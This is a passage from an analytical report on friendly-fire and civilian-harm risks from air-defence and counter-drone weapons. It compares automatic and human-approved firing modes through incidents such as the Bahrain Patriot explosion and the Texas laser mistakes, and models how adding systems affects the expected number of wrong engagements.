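| F-15Es, 2026 | Reportedly a Kuwaiti pilot | Probably the jets' appearance | Unknown |
| F-16, 2026 | Another US aircraft; details unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Apart from broken guns, stray rounds and interceptors that switch targets, almost every wrong engagement begins when a person or system misidentifies an object. Calling identification the main cause therefore explains less than it seems to. The firing mode affects whether a misidentification leads to a shot, so a safer mode can prevent accidents even if identification does not improve.

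In a hypothetical example, a ship's system misclassifies 10 of every 100,000 friendly flights as missiles. In automatic mode, supervisors stop one of the ten engagements and nine go ahead. In semi-automatic mode, operators refuse four and approve six. Switching from automatic to semi-automatic mode would therefore prevent a third of the accidents, while halving the misclassifications would prevent half.

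People can also fire at aircraft that the machine has classified correctly or not flagged at all. If they did so five times in the same 100,000 flights, semi-automatic mode would lead to 11 wrong engagements, compared with nine in automatic mode. On these numbers, human control looks more dangerous, and the Vincennes case appears to support this view. A system in automatic mode against cruise missiles only, with suitably narrow criteria, would probably have ignored an airliner climbing through 12,000 feet.

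However, the comparison holds only if automatic mode stops the crew from firing on their own judgement, and it normally doesn't. With the system in automatic mode against missiles, a captain can still order a shot at a supposed F-14. The five human errors would then occur in both modes, giving 14 wrong engagements in automatic mode and 11 in semi-automatic. Rogers's mistake is strong evidence that people misread good data, but not that switching on automatic mode would have saved the airliner. Only a rule that barred the crew from firing without the system's agreement could have saved it, and such a rule would leave the ship exposed whenever the system missed a real attack.

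Accident counts don't show which mode is safer either. Human decisions to fire killed 316 people in the two cruiser cases and the Black Hawk shootdown, while White's was the only death in these cases from a Patriot missile that clearly launched automatically. But people have decided most shots, and most of the dead were on one airliner. Suppose 95% of exposures are under human approval. If both modes were equally dangerous, 20 accidents would on average include 19 under human approval and one in automatic mode. Even if automatic mode were five times as dangerous, there would still be 19 accidents under human approval for every five in automatic mode.

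Relative to the number of enemy attacks, people seem to fire at friendly aircraft less often than automatic systems do, but the comparison is weak. According to Marine Corps Times, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times between October 2023 and the Gettysburg incident, in which the cruiser fired at two friendly jets. In 2003, Patriot batteries fired at two friendly aircraft while engaging nine missiles. The Navy figure counts attempted attacks, whereas the Patriot figure counts engagements. Both ratios also depend on how often the enemy fires, and neither set of engagements took place entirely in one mode. Crews are also more likely to choose automatic mode when threats are fast and numerous, and those conditions would make human decisions worse too.

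Human control therefore does not always prevent fratricide, but this does not show that automatic mode is equally safe. A fair comparison would test both on the same friendly and hostile tracks, at the same speeds and with the same IFF faults, and count both the wrong shots and the missiles missed. Militaries could do this by replaying recorded operations in simulators. CNA's report recommends a similar comparison of how often autonomous and other weapons hit unintended targets. Lewis adds that a lower rate for autonomous weapons could support using them as a precaution to protect civilians.

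## Harm to civilians from interceptors and counter-drone weapons

Defensive fire can harm civilians in three ways. A crew or system may mistake a civilian object, such as an airliner, for a threat. An interceptor may miss or fail and come down where people live. Or it may destroy the right target, but the wreckage falls on someone. Human approval can prevent a shot at an airliner, although it did not prevent the shooting down of Iran Air 655. Approval can do little about an interceptor that fails after launch, and it reduces harm from wreckage only if the person considers where the pieces will land.

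A failed interceptor is hard to classify under the Pentagon's definition of an unintended engagement, because the crew meant to attack a threat but the missile exploded over people who were not the target.

### Two airliners

On 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq and put its air defences on alert for a counter-attack. A few hours later, a Revolutionary Guards unit near Tehran fired two short-range missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, which had just taken off from the city. All 176 people aboard died.

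Iran's civil aviation investigators reported in 2021 that the air defence unit had moved its launch vehicle and failed to realign it with north. The system detected an airliner leaving Tehran but displayed its direction with an error of 107 degrees, so the plane seemed to be approaching the city. The operator tried to report the target, but his message did not reach the command centre. He then fired without the required permission. A Canadian government team found no evidence of premeditation, but criticised Iran for leaving the airspace open to airliners.

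On this account, a person rather than an automatic mode chose to fire at flight 752. The case still shows the weakness of a rule that the equipment does not enforce, because the operator needed permission from the command centre but the launcher could fire without it.

Less is certain about Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243. On 25 December 2024 it was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, during a drone attack on the region, according to OC Media's *Deadly Azerbaijan Airlines crash sheds light on twin crises of migrant labour*. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kazakh investigation into Aktau plane crash concludes external objects caused disaster* (2025) reports that something struck the aircraft twice in quick succession. It crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. Jamming, probably part of the defence against the drones, disrupted its satellite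 navigation on the way, so jamming can also endanger an airliner.

Kazakh investigators found that fragments of an iron-based alloy had pierced the AZAL airliner, according to Report.az's *Interim report says AZAL plane was shot down over Grozny*. Azerbaijani government sources blamed a Pantsir-S, a Russian vehicle armed with guns and missiles. President Putin at first refused to admit that Russian air defences were responsible, then admitted it in October 2025, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin admits Russian responsibility for causing AZAL plane crash in Aktau* (2025). He said two missiles had exploded about ten metres from the airliner and mentioned a technical fault in the air defence system.

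The crew may therefore have mistaken the airliner for a drone, or missiles fired at something else may have exploded near it. In a leaked note that an Azerbaijani outlet attributed to a Russian captain, the writer accepted responsibility for passing on the final order to shoot down the flight. The note supports the first explanation, but nobody has publicly verified it. Caucasian Knot's *Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport has not closed its investigation* (2026) reports that the Kazakh investigation was still open in May 2026. The investigation's interim findings concern the damage to the aircraft, not the decision to fire.

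### The explosion in Bahrain

Before dawn on 9 March 2026, ten days into the war with Iran, an explosion over the Mahazza neighbourhood on Bahrain's Sitra island injured 32 people, the youngest two months old, and damaged about 60 homes. Iran attacked the island's oil refinery the same night. CENTCOM said that an Iranian drone had struck the neighbourhood and called reports of a failed Patriot missile a "LIE".

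Three researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California reached a different conclusion. Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, judge it most likely that an American Patriot interceptor failed and exploded over the houses. (This is Jeffrey Lewis, not Larry Lewis of CNA.)

The researchers' main evidence is a video filmed about a kilometre from a Patriot battery at Riffa, some seven kilometres from the damaged homes. It shows an interceptor flying at a low angle, well below the steep smoke trail of an earlier one. The interceptor was about 240 metres above sea level when it disappeared behind a building, and a flash followed 1.3 seconds later. The researchers estimate its speed at 1.1 to 1.3 kilometres a second, so it would have travelled another 1,400 to 1,700 metres before the flash. The neighbourhood was between 1,000 and 1,700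 metres beyond the point where it disappeared, depending on which launcher fired it.

The soundtrack is consistent with a flash over Mahazza. Sound from the neighbourhood would take nearly 22 seconds to reach the camera, and the recording ends 19 seconds after the flash with no audible explosion. This rules out a much closer explosion, but does not by itself show that the flash was over Mahazza.

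The damage suggests an explosion in the air, because it extended along four streets and satellite images showed no crater. Fragments also pierced a house about 120 metres beyond the main area, in line with the interceptor's path. A Shahed-136, a common Iranian attack drone, normally explodes on impact and would leave one point of severe damage. The PAC-2, an older type of Patriot interceptor, carries an 84-kilogram warhead that scatters metal fragments.

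The researchers attribute the battery to the United States because it had been at Riffa since at least 2009, while Bahrain received its first Patriots in 2024 and built sites with a different layout. Three outside specialists found no reason to dispute the analysis, according to Reuters' *Patriot Missile Involved in Bahrain Blast Likely U.S. Operated, Analysis Finds* (2026). The researchers have moderate-to-high confidence that an American interceptor flew over the neighbourhood, but they are less sure why it exploded. They consider four explanations:

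| Explanation | Type of harm | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battery fired two interceptors at one target, and the second failed | Failed interceptor | The second flew much lower than the first | The crew may have aimed low on purpose |
| The interceptor hit a low-flying drone | Debris and blast from a correct interception | Iranian drones attacked Sitra that night | No public evidence of a drone over the houses |
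| The interceptor pursued a false track | Misidentification | It would explain a low shot with no drone | No direct evidence |
| The interceptor missed and fell into the sea, and a drone exploded | Iranian attack | It matches the first official accounts | The drone would have had to explode in the air just as the interceptor passed |

Bahrain changed its account after Reuters sent it questions. On 21 March a government spokesperson said that a Patriot had intercepted a drone in the air and saved lives (Landay, Pell and El Dahan, 2026, *Exclusive-Bahrain cites Patriot interception in March 9 Iranian drone incident*). The spokesperson denied any malfunction and would not say whose battery had fired. Bahrain had now accepted that a Patriot was involved in the explosion, so the main remaining dispute is whether there was a drone.

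The lack of drone wreckage only modestly favours the researchers' explanation. The researchers and Reuters also could not obtain images of interceptor fragments, although both sides agree that there was an interceptor. Several people declined to speak to Reuters for fear of reprisals, and Bahrain had arrested people for posting videos of attacks, so drone wreckage could also have gone unseen. A failed interceptor remains the best explanation, mainly because the two flight paths differ.

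Later statements have not settled what caused the injuries. In June, Bahrain's National Institution for Human Rights, a state body, attributed them to Iranian drones, and its entry on the attack does not mention a Patriot (*Documenting Violations Resulting from the Iranian Aggression against the Kingdom of Bahrain*, 2026). Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian casualties, still classed the incident as "contested" on 10 July.

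No public account gives the battery's firing mode. If the interceptor failed after a sound decision to launch, the mode made no difference. If the interceptor followed its intended path low over the houses, a person with time to approve the shot might have refused it or accepted the danger in order to stop a drone.

### Falling wreckage

A successful interception breaks the missile or drone into pieces that keep moving, adds debris from the interceptor, and may leave fuel or explosives intact. Crews also often fire Patriot interceptors in pairs to improve the chance of a hit, which adds a second interceptor that can fail or fall.

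The Bahraini human rights body lists several casualties from fragments. On 2 March, pieces of a missile fell on a ship under maintenance, killing a worker and injuring two others. Bahrain's state news agency said the missile had been intercepted. On 8 March, fragments of an Iranian missile injured four people in Muharraq and hit a university building, shops and a desalination plant. In April, pieces of a drone slightly injured two people on Sitra.

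The cause of such deaths can be uncertain. Airwars records what appears to be the same death on 2 March as the result of an alleged drone strike on an American-flagged tanker. Governments under attack also have little reason to distinguish weapons that hit their targets from those their own defences broke up overhead, since they hold the attacker responsible for both.

### Drones, birds and balloons

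A ship's defensive gun system can identify an anti-ship missile partly by its speed, because few harmless objects fly so fast just above the waves. Small drones are harder to distinguish from harmless objects. Many fly at the speed of a bird, reflect about as much radar energy, and can hover or turn like a police or hobby drone. A balloon can also be mistaken for a drone, since it drifts slowly and may have a reflective metal coating. IFF helps little, because birds, balloons and most civilian drones cannot reply to its signals.

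There are also far more harmless objects to mistake for a threat. The United States has over 1.7 million registered drones, according to Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). Officials counted more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the country's southern border in the last six months of 2024, or about 150 a day.

With so much harmless traffic, even accurate software would produce mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical case, a radar near a city tracks 1,000 small objects in a day, five of them hostile drones. The software flags all five, but it also flags 1% of the rest, or about ten harmless objects, so two-thirds of its alerts are false. A defender who fired at every alert would be firing close to homes and aircraft.

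### Two mistakes with a laser in Texas

Two incidents in February 2026 show how this happens. In the first, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) used a laser borrowed from the Pentagon near El Paso, a city of nearly 700,000 people. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) reports that CBP shot down what turned out to be Mylar balloons, which are made of shiny metallised plastic. An American official gave NPR a similar account, according to Michigan Public (2026), but described a single party balloon that CBP had mistaken for a cartel's drone. The Associated Press instead reported that the laser did not hit a target, so the evidence that CBP misidentified the target is stronger than the evidence that it hit one.

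CBP had not coordinated the shot with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA closed the airspace around El Paso for a few hours, and airlines cancelled flights. The government publicly blamed the closure on a cartel drone.

The second mistake came on 25 February, when soldiers near Fort Hancock shot down a CBP drone, according to *FAA, Pentagon sign agreement on deploying anti-drone laser system near Mexico* (Shepardson, 2026). The agencies involved said afterwards that the drone had seemed threatening and was flying in military airspace. CBP had launched it without telling the military task force on the border, so advance notice could have prevented the shot, even with the same laser and sensors.

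In March, officials tested the Army's version of the laser, AMP-HEL, at White Sands in New Mexico. They fired it at the fuselage of a retired Boeing 767 to measure the damage, because a beam that misses a drone can continue towards an aircraft behind it. They also flew aircraft behind simulated targets to check that an automatic lock would prevent the operator from firing. At one point the laser shut down unexpectedly, and the testers worked out that it had picked up the signal of an unrelated aircraft heading for an airport at Albuquerque, miles away. Colonel Scott McLellan, deputy director of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, said that operators almost have to force the laser to fire.

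The FAA and the Pentagon signed a safety agreement on 10 April. FAA (2026) said that the laser did "not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft". That conclusion is about aircraft near the beam. As officials described it, the lock would not help an operator distinguish between a balloon, a CBP drone and a cartel's drone. Operators misidentified a small object in both February incidents.

Soldiers began using the laser against drones again on 25 August. *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future* (Lopez, 2026) reports that soldiers judged the first drones hostile because people were using them to support activities that physically threatened American personnel. Judging a drone by what it does takes longer than matching its speed to a stored range, but soldiers often have enough time when the drone is slow.

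Military officials told CBS News that the laser had brought down 11 drones in under two weeks, while the number of drones probing the border in the Rio Grande Valley fell by about 75% (*Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%*, 2026). According to MiGFlug's *AMP-HEL* (2026), the officer who gave the 75% figure would not disclose the starting number. Without that number or a longer record, it is hard to tell a lasting effect from an ordinary fluctuation.

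### What the machine may do without an order

Counter-drone weapons described as "automated" divide the work between people and software in very different ways. An AMP-HEL operator sits inside a vehicle and aims the laser with a tablet and a game controller, but the software can block the shot. Smash, an Israeli rifle sight, tracks a drone and delays the shot until the aim is right, but a soldier must choose the target and squeeze the trigger.

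| Weapon | What the machine does | Can it fire without an order? |
|---|---|---|
| AMP-HEL laser | Blocks a shot when it detects a protected aircraft | No, as publicly described; an operator aims and fires |
| Smash rifle sight | Tracks the target and times the shot | No |
| C-RAM gun | Detects, tracks, aims and fires | Yes, unless the commander requires consent |
| Patriot | Detects, tracks, classifies and launches | Yes, in automatic mode |

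With the AMP-HEL laser, a person fires and an automatic lock can stop the shot, which reverses the usual arrangement of a person supervising a machine. Both would have to fail before the beam endangered an airliner. If an operator would wrongly fire with an aircraft behind the target once in 1,000 shots, and the lock failed once in 100 times, an aircraft would be in danger once in 100,000 shots. This holds only if the two failures are independent, and they might not be, because the operator and the lock might both miss an aircraft with a broken transponder.

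Jammers and microwave weapons disable a drone without firing a projectile, which reduces the danger from stray rounds. But a disabled drone still falls, and jamming can affect other aircraft.

### Lives saved and lives endangered

Interception probably saved many more lives in Bahrain than it took. By 9 March the country's forces had intercepted 164 drones and 95 ballistic missiles by their own count, according to Gujarat Samachar's *Iran’s fresh drone attack on Bahrain injures 32, including children* (2026). Up to that day, the incidents in the human rights body's list that may have resulted from defensive fire had killed one person and injured 38. Interception saved lives on balance if at least two of those 259 weapons would each have killed someone.

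Human Rights Watch's *Iran Unlawful Strikes Across Gulf Endanger Civilians* (2026) reports that many Iranian attacks on the Gulf states hit homes, hotels and civilian airports. A drone that reached a building in Manama on 10 March killed a woman and injured eight people, and another that evaded the defences at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait killed six soldiers. Any estimate based on these figures is rough, because Bahrain supplied its own count of interceptions and the list of casualties may be incomplete.

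A good overall result does not justify every shot. The Middlebury researchers estimate that a PAC-2 warhead contains about 50 kilograms of explosive, as much as the entire warhead of a Shahed-136 weighs. An interceptor that explodes low over a neighbourhood therefore poses a similar danger to people there as the drone does. The researchers called such a shot "irresponsible" if the crew took it deliberately. Bahrain replied that the drone would have killed many people if it had hit the houses.

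Which of them is right depends on where the drone was going. If it was about to hit an apartment block, an explosion overhead could be the lesser harm. If it was heading for the refinery, the interception moved the danger from an industrial site to people's homes. A defender should therefore compare the harm expected where the threat would land with the harm expected under the interceptor's path. On a small island, the defender may be able to fire earlier and bring the wreckage down in the sea, if the radar detects the drone in time.

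### The same gun at sea and over a town

Phalanx and its land-based version, C-RAM, use much the same gun but different ammunition. The naval gun fires solid metal darts at about 1,100 metres a second. Naval Gazing explains that they contain no explosive and are meant to pierce an incoming missile's warhead and set it off. The early gun fired 50 rounds a second, so a four-second engagement sent out 200 darts, and any that miss stay dangerous until they land. On the open sea they usually hit only water, but darts have struck a nearby ship, USS Missouri.

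C-RAM's explosive rounds carry a tracer, a burning compound that makes their path visible. When the tracer burns out, the round destroys itself, so people below face small fragments instead of an intact projectile. The protection is imperfect because some rounds may fail to self-destruct. Later Phalanx guns fire 75 rounds a second. If 2% of the rounds in a four-second burst failed, six of the 300 would come down intact and still explosive.

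Self-destructing rounds also take time to burn out. A round fired steeply at a falling mortar shell burns out high in the air, but one fired almost level at a low drone could hit a building first. Over a town, crews therefore need to block the gun from firing in certain directions and below certain angles, even with this safer ammunition.

A naval gun placed beside a city also needs narrower firing criteria, a link to air traffic control and, when the threat is slow enough, a person's consent before it fires. Far out at sea, a fast object flying low towards the ship is probably a missile, and the crew can track the few friendly aircraft nearby. Near a city, the gun's radar may pick up airliners, ambulance helicopters and hobby drones all day.

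## Whether more systems mean more accidents

The argument's fourth premise is that adding systems creates more exposures, and that the risk per exposure does not fall enough to offset the increase. The first claim follows almost from arithmetic alone. The second depends on how new systems affect one another and the people who use them, and nobody has published the data needed to settle it.

### The expected number of wrong engagements

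The average number of wrong engagements over a period, such as a war, is the product of three quantities:

expected wrong engagements = exposures × chance of a wrong firing decision × chance that nobody stops it

The formula covers wrong firing decisions that the system makes, not shots that people start on their own judgement. In semi-automatic mode, failing to stop a wrong decision means approving the system's wrong recommendation.

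A flight that passes five batteries counts as five exposures. If a force doubles the number of batteries along the routes its aircraft use and nothing else changes, it doubles the exposures and the expected number of wrong engagements. Adding a battery on a coast where almost no aircraft fly barely increases either number.

The chance of at least one wrong engagement is 1 − e^(−expected number of wrong engagements), where e is about 2.718. This formula comes from multiplying the chances that each exposure passes safely. In 2003, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, or one shootdown per 20,500 sorties. If every sortie ran that risk independently, the chance that all of them would pass safely was (1 − 1/20,500)^41,000, which is about e^(−2), or 14%. The chance of at least one shootdown was therefore 86%.

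| Scenario | Expected wrong engagements | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2003 | 2 | 86% |
| Twice the exposures | 4 | 98% |
| One-tenth of the error rate | 0.2 | 18% |
| Twice the exposures and one-tenth of the error rate | 0.4 | 33% |

Doubling the exposures doubles the expected number of accidents. If accidents were rare, it also almost doubles the chance of at least one, but if an accident was already likely, it raises that chance only slightly.

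Even a very reliable weapon can have accidents on this scale. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* describes hypothetical autonomous weapons that perform perfectly 99.99% of the time. At that rate, 41,000 flights would result in about four failures, twice as many as in 2003.

### How little two shootdowns prove

These calculations treat two shootdowns per war as the true average, but two is only the number that happened in one war. A true average of one or four could easily have produced the same result. The usual 95% range for a count of two runs from about 0.2 to 7. If the true average were at the bottom of that range, a war would bring two or more shootdowns only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the top, a war would bring two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Across the range, the rate goes from about one shootdown in 169,000 sorties to one in 5,700, and the chance of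 at least one shootdown in a war goes from 22% to over 99%.

With so few events, even a large change is hard to detect. Suppose two wars are alike except that the second has twice the exposures, so we expect two shootdowns in the first and four in the second. The second war would have more shootdowns only 73% of the time. A war with 41,000 sorties and no shootdowns also wouldn't prove that the Army had fixed Patriot, because when the expected number is two, there will be none 14% of the time.

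Sorties are also a poor measure of exposures. The Defense Science Board counted up to 40 American Patriot fire units in the war and 22 from coalition partners. If every flight had passed 60 units once, there would have been about 2.5 million exposures and one shootdown for every 1.2 million. To estimate the effect of adding a unit, a planner needs a rate per exposure, because a rate per sortie doesn't account for the number of units.

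Using a rate per sortie also means assuming that every shootdown began with a real aircraft. In Hawley's account, the F/A-18 shootdown began with a false track. The number of false tracks may depend less on how many aircraft are flying than on how many radars are operating near one another and for how long. For a false track to lead to a shootdown, a friendly aircraft must also be close enough for the interceptor to find it. The Tornado and F/A-18 shootdowns therefore need separate rates, each based on a single event. When one event has been observed, the 95% range for the expected number is about 0.03 to 5.6.

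The two shootdowns also seem to have happened in different modes. According to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), the battery that hit the Tornado needed human approval for each engagement.

Finally, the record shows only how often the system made a wrong decision and nobody stopped it. One shootdown in 20,500 flights could mean that the system made one wrong decision in 20,500 flights and crews stopped none, or that it made one in 2,050 and crews stopped nine out of ten. Removing human supervision would make no difference in the first case but would multiply accidents by ten in the second.

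### When friendly aircraft far outnumber missiles

A base rate is how common something is before anyone looks at the evidence in a particular case. In Iraq in 2003, friendly flights outnumbered missiles by about 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, even a weapon that rarely mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile can fire a large share of its shots at friendly aircraft. The table assumes a battery that fires at 99% of missiles and at one in every 10,000 friendly aircraft.

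| Friendly aircraft per missile | Correct shots per 100 missiles | Wrong shots per 100 missiles | Share of shots that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 4,000 | 99 | 40 | 29% |
| 40,000 | 99 | 400 | 80% |

The battery is equally accurate in every row. To keep wrong shots to 1% of the total with nine missiles and 41,000 sorties, it would have to fire at no more than one friendly flight in about 450,000.

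Commanders tend to defend the most threatened places first, so later systems go where the base rate of attacks is lower. Friendly or civilian traffic may be just as heavy there. Each additional system then adds about as much risk as the one before but prevents fewer losses.

Domestic counter-drone defence is an extreme case, since nearly everything that flies over an American city is harmless. *One year in, America’s counter-drone task force* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's task force wants to "normalize" the use of counter-drone equipment in law enforcement and public safety. In that setting, an error rate that may be acceptable for a jammer or a weapon that needs an operator's approval would be unacceptable for a gun that fires automatically.

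### Interference between systems

Risk can grow faster than the number of systems if they interfere with one another. Ten radars form 45 pairs and 20 form 190, so doubling the radars in one area more than quadruples the pairs that could interfere. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, accepts the explanation that neighbouring Patriot radars produced "ghost tracks" of ballistic missiles. If so, placing more batteries close together around an advancing army could create false tracks much faster than it adds protection. The effect would be weaker if the added radars were spread along a front twice as long, because each radar would have no more neighbours than before.

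Decoys can have a similar effect. Any ship's chaff might trigger the gun on any other ship nearby, as USS Missouri's chaff did in 1991. This can happen in two ways with two ships and in 12 ways with four.

Data links create further paths for error. *Machine Failing* recounts a possible explanation for why the crew of USS Vincennes thought Iran Air 655 was descending, based on evidence that Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway collected. Vincennes and another American ship, USS Sides, shared a data link meant to give them the same picture, and each had given the airliner a track number. Aegis may have automatically kept the number from Sides and dropped its own. When the Vincennes crew looked up the old number moments later, the computer had already assigned it to a US Navy aircraft that was descending to land on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. If this explanation is right, the crew got the wrong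 aircraft's height. *Machine Failing* argues that the designers should have foreseen the problem and added an alert for changed numbers.

These examples show that interference can happen, but not how quickly it grows as more systems are added. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the Patriot incidents, and the ghost-track explanation is based on only one shootdown.

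### The same fault in every weapon

Identical weapons usually run the same software, so they can all share a fault. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause disables or misleads several systems that seemed independent. Scharre's example is the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, where an earthquake cut the outside power and the resulting tsunami flooded 12 of the 13 backup generators.

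Scharre argues that people offer some protection against widespread accidents because thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once. A fleet of autonomous weapons with the same flaw could all fail the same way at once, and he warns of "mass fratricide" if they kept firing until they ran out of ammunition.

He is concerned more with the size of accidents than with their average number. Suppose a force has 100 weapons, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing at a friendly aircraft during an operation.

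| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong shots | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Wrong shots if an accident happens | Almost always one or two | 100 |

The average number of wrongful firings is the same in both cases, but accidents are much rarer with a shared fault, and any that happens is catastrophic. Doubling the force to 200 weapons would double the expected number of wrongful firings in either case. With independent faults, the increase would come mostly from a higher chance of an accident, while with a shared fault that chance would stay the same and the accident would be twice as large.

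A shared fault is less likely to cause many accidents in defensive weapons than in the roaming attack drones that Scharre mainly discusses, because a battery cannot go looking for targets. Many shootdowns would occur only if many friendly aircraft flew within range of many batteries in the conditions that trigger the fault, as could happen when a large strike force returns home. Scharre thinks the conditions behind the Tornado shootdown would probably have recurred if nobody had been able to halt Patriot, but that those behind the F/A-18 shootdown were too unusual to be likely to recur.

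Differences among human operators are also a weaker safeguard than he suggests. Patriot crews had learned from the same trainers to trust the same labels, and the IFF software fault that misled the crew of USS Gettysburg affected Aegis ships across the Navy. If operators all see the same false information and have learned the same response, they will tend to make the same mistakes.

One advantage of a shared fault is that a single correction can repair every weapon, but the correction has to arrive in time. In February 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran. *Machine Failing* explains that a timing error in the software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they had not treated it as urgent because they doubted crews would run the system that long without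 restarting it.

### When more systems reduce the risk

An extra system can also reduce the risk of a wrong shot if commanders use it to check the others. Suppose two radars with different designs watch the same approach and err independently. Each wrongly labels 1 in 1,000 friendly aircraft as a missile and correctly recognises 95% of real missiles. The rates of wrong shots and missed missiles then depend on whether a launch requires a detection from one radar or both.

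| Rule for firing | Friendly aircraft fired at | Missiles fired at |
|---|---|---|
| One radar alone | 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| Either of two radars | About 1 in 500 | 99.75% |
| Both radars must agree | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 90% |

The same purchase could therefore double the danger to pilots or cut it a thousandfold. Requiring agreement also lets twice as many missiles through, so crews under attack will be tempted to use the looser rule. The thousandfold reduction depends on the radars making different mistakes. If a tenth of each radar's errors had a cause that also misled the other, such as a broken transponder, both would be wrong about one aircraft in 10,000. In 2003, two batteries reported the same false missile. They were in effect applying this check with two similar radars, and both errors may have had the same cause.

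Shared identification can improve every battery at once. If a new link halves the chance of a wrong firing decision at every battery, a force could double its exposures with no more expected accidents. A force that triples its exposures would need to cut the risk per exposure to a third to keep expected accidents from rising.

Layers of defence can reduce the risk to friendly aircraft. If long-range interceptors stop nearly all missiles far from the ship, the captain can keep the close-in gun in standby more often, which makes it safer for friendly helicopters to fly nearby. The interceptors also leave more time for a human decision than the gun does. But this benefit depends on the captain actually switching the gun to standby. If he leaves both weapons in automatic mode, either one could fire at a friendly aircraft.

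A commander with two batteries covering the same route can let one fire and hold the other in reserve. The reserve battery adds protection against a breakdown without adding a second weapon that might fire by mistake.

People may also respond to extra protection by becoming less careful. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which argues that adding guards to nuclear sites can make them less secure. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists three mechanisms from Sagan's work:

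- *Common-mode error* is a single cause that defeats several guards.
- *Social shirking* means that each guard relies on the others to be vigilant.
- *Overcompensation* means that people take more risks because they feel protected.

Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation of a simple security system supported two of the three mechanisms. It modelled guards rather than missile crews, but all three have plausible equivalents in air defence. For example, an operator may assume that headquarters has checked a track, and a planner may route aircraft closer to batteries because a new identification system seems reliable.

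### Normal accidents and high reliability

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general theory of why such safeguards fail. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable when a system's parts interact in complex ways that operators cannot fully see, and when those parts are also tightly coupled, with no slack between one event and the next.

His main example, which Scharre summarises, was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. A relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes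 to discover that the relief valve was open.

Scharre considers both Patriot shootdowns normal accidents. The theory fits the F/A-18 well, because a false track, an apparent confirmation and a launcher setting combined within seconds in a way the crew did not understand. It fits the Tornado less well, because operators and pilots already knew most of Patriot's weaknesses in identifying friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing*, which makes this point, offers the explanation that the contractor developed the software in a fixed sequence and soldiers tried it only near the end, when changing the basic design was too expensive. On that view, accidents depend on how a military buys its weapons as well as on how many it has.

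The claim that accidents are inevitable is weaker than it sounds, because it is true of any accident rate above zero if one waits long enough. If a fleet averages one wrong engagement every 20 years, for example, the chance of at least one is 63% over 20 years and 95% over 60. Scharre says that designers often cannot predict the rate accurately. Perrow's more distinctive claim is that precautions add parts and interactions of their own, which limits how far they can reduce the rate.

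The main reply comes from high-reliability theory. Its supporters argue that organisations can run dangerous technology very safely if they train constantly, pay attention to small failures, and give experienced people freedom to respond to surprises. They cite aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers as examples. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reproduces Sagan's comparison of the two theories. The last column of the table below applies that comparison to air defence.

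| Issue | High-reliability theory | Normal-accident theory | Evidence from air defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Makes a reliable system from unreliable parts | Hides interactions and encourages risk-taking | A second Patriot battery strengthened a false belief in 2003 |
| Learning | Organisations learn from accidents and simulations | Faulty reporting and denial of responsibility get in the way | The Army retrained its crews, but similar errors continued in tests |
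| Priorities | Safety comes first | Safety competes with other aims | A battery that never fires is safe for pilots but useless against missiles |
| Authority | People on the spot need freedom to respond | Tight coupling also requires central control | Batteries may lack information, while headquarters may lack time |

The air defence evidence supports Perrow on most of these points, but it comes largely from one weapon whose crews were poorly trained, so it does not show that a better organisation would fail in the same way. UNIDIR also questions high-reliability methods, because a careful crew may be unable to correct a highly autonomous weapon whose internal workings it cannot observe.

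The theories also suggest different effects of growth. An organisation that learns well gains experience from each new unit, so its risk per exposure may fall. The risk may rise if an organisation expands faster than it can train people. Suppose experienced crews fail to stop 30% of wrong engagements and new crews fail to stop 60%. If a force doubles its batteries by adding new crews, its average failure rate rises to 45%. With twice as many exposures, it would have three times as many accidents. That would fall to twice the original number once the new crews became as good as the old ones, which for Patriot could take years.

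### How many systems militaries are buying

Official American sources show a large planned increase in air defence, but they mostly give figures for missiles and money. The Department of Defense's *FY2027 Weapons* (2026) describes a budget request of $82.2 billion for missile defence and related programmes, including hypersonic weapons, for the year that began on 1 October 2026.

| Purchase | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 | Probable effect on exposures |
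|---|---|---|---|
| THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles inside or above the atmosphere | 55 | 857 | Small, because few aircraft resemble their targets |
| SM-3 interceptors, which Aegis ships fire at ballistic missiles in space | 54 | 214 | Small, for the same reason |
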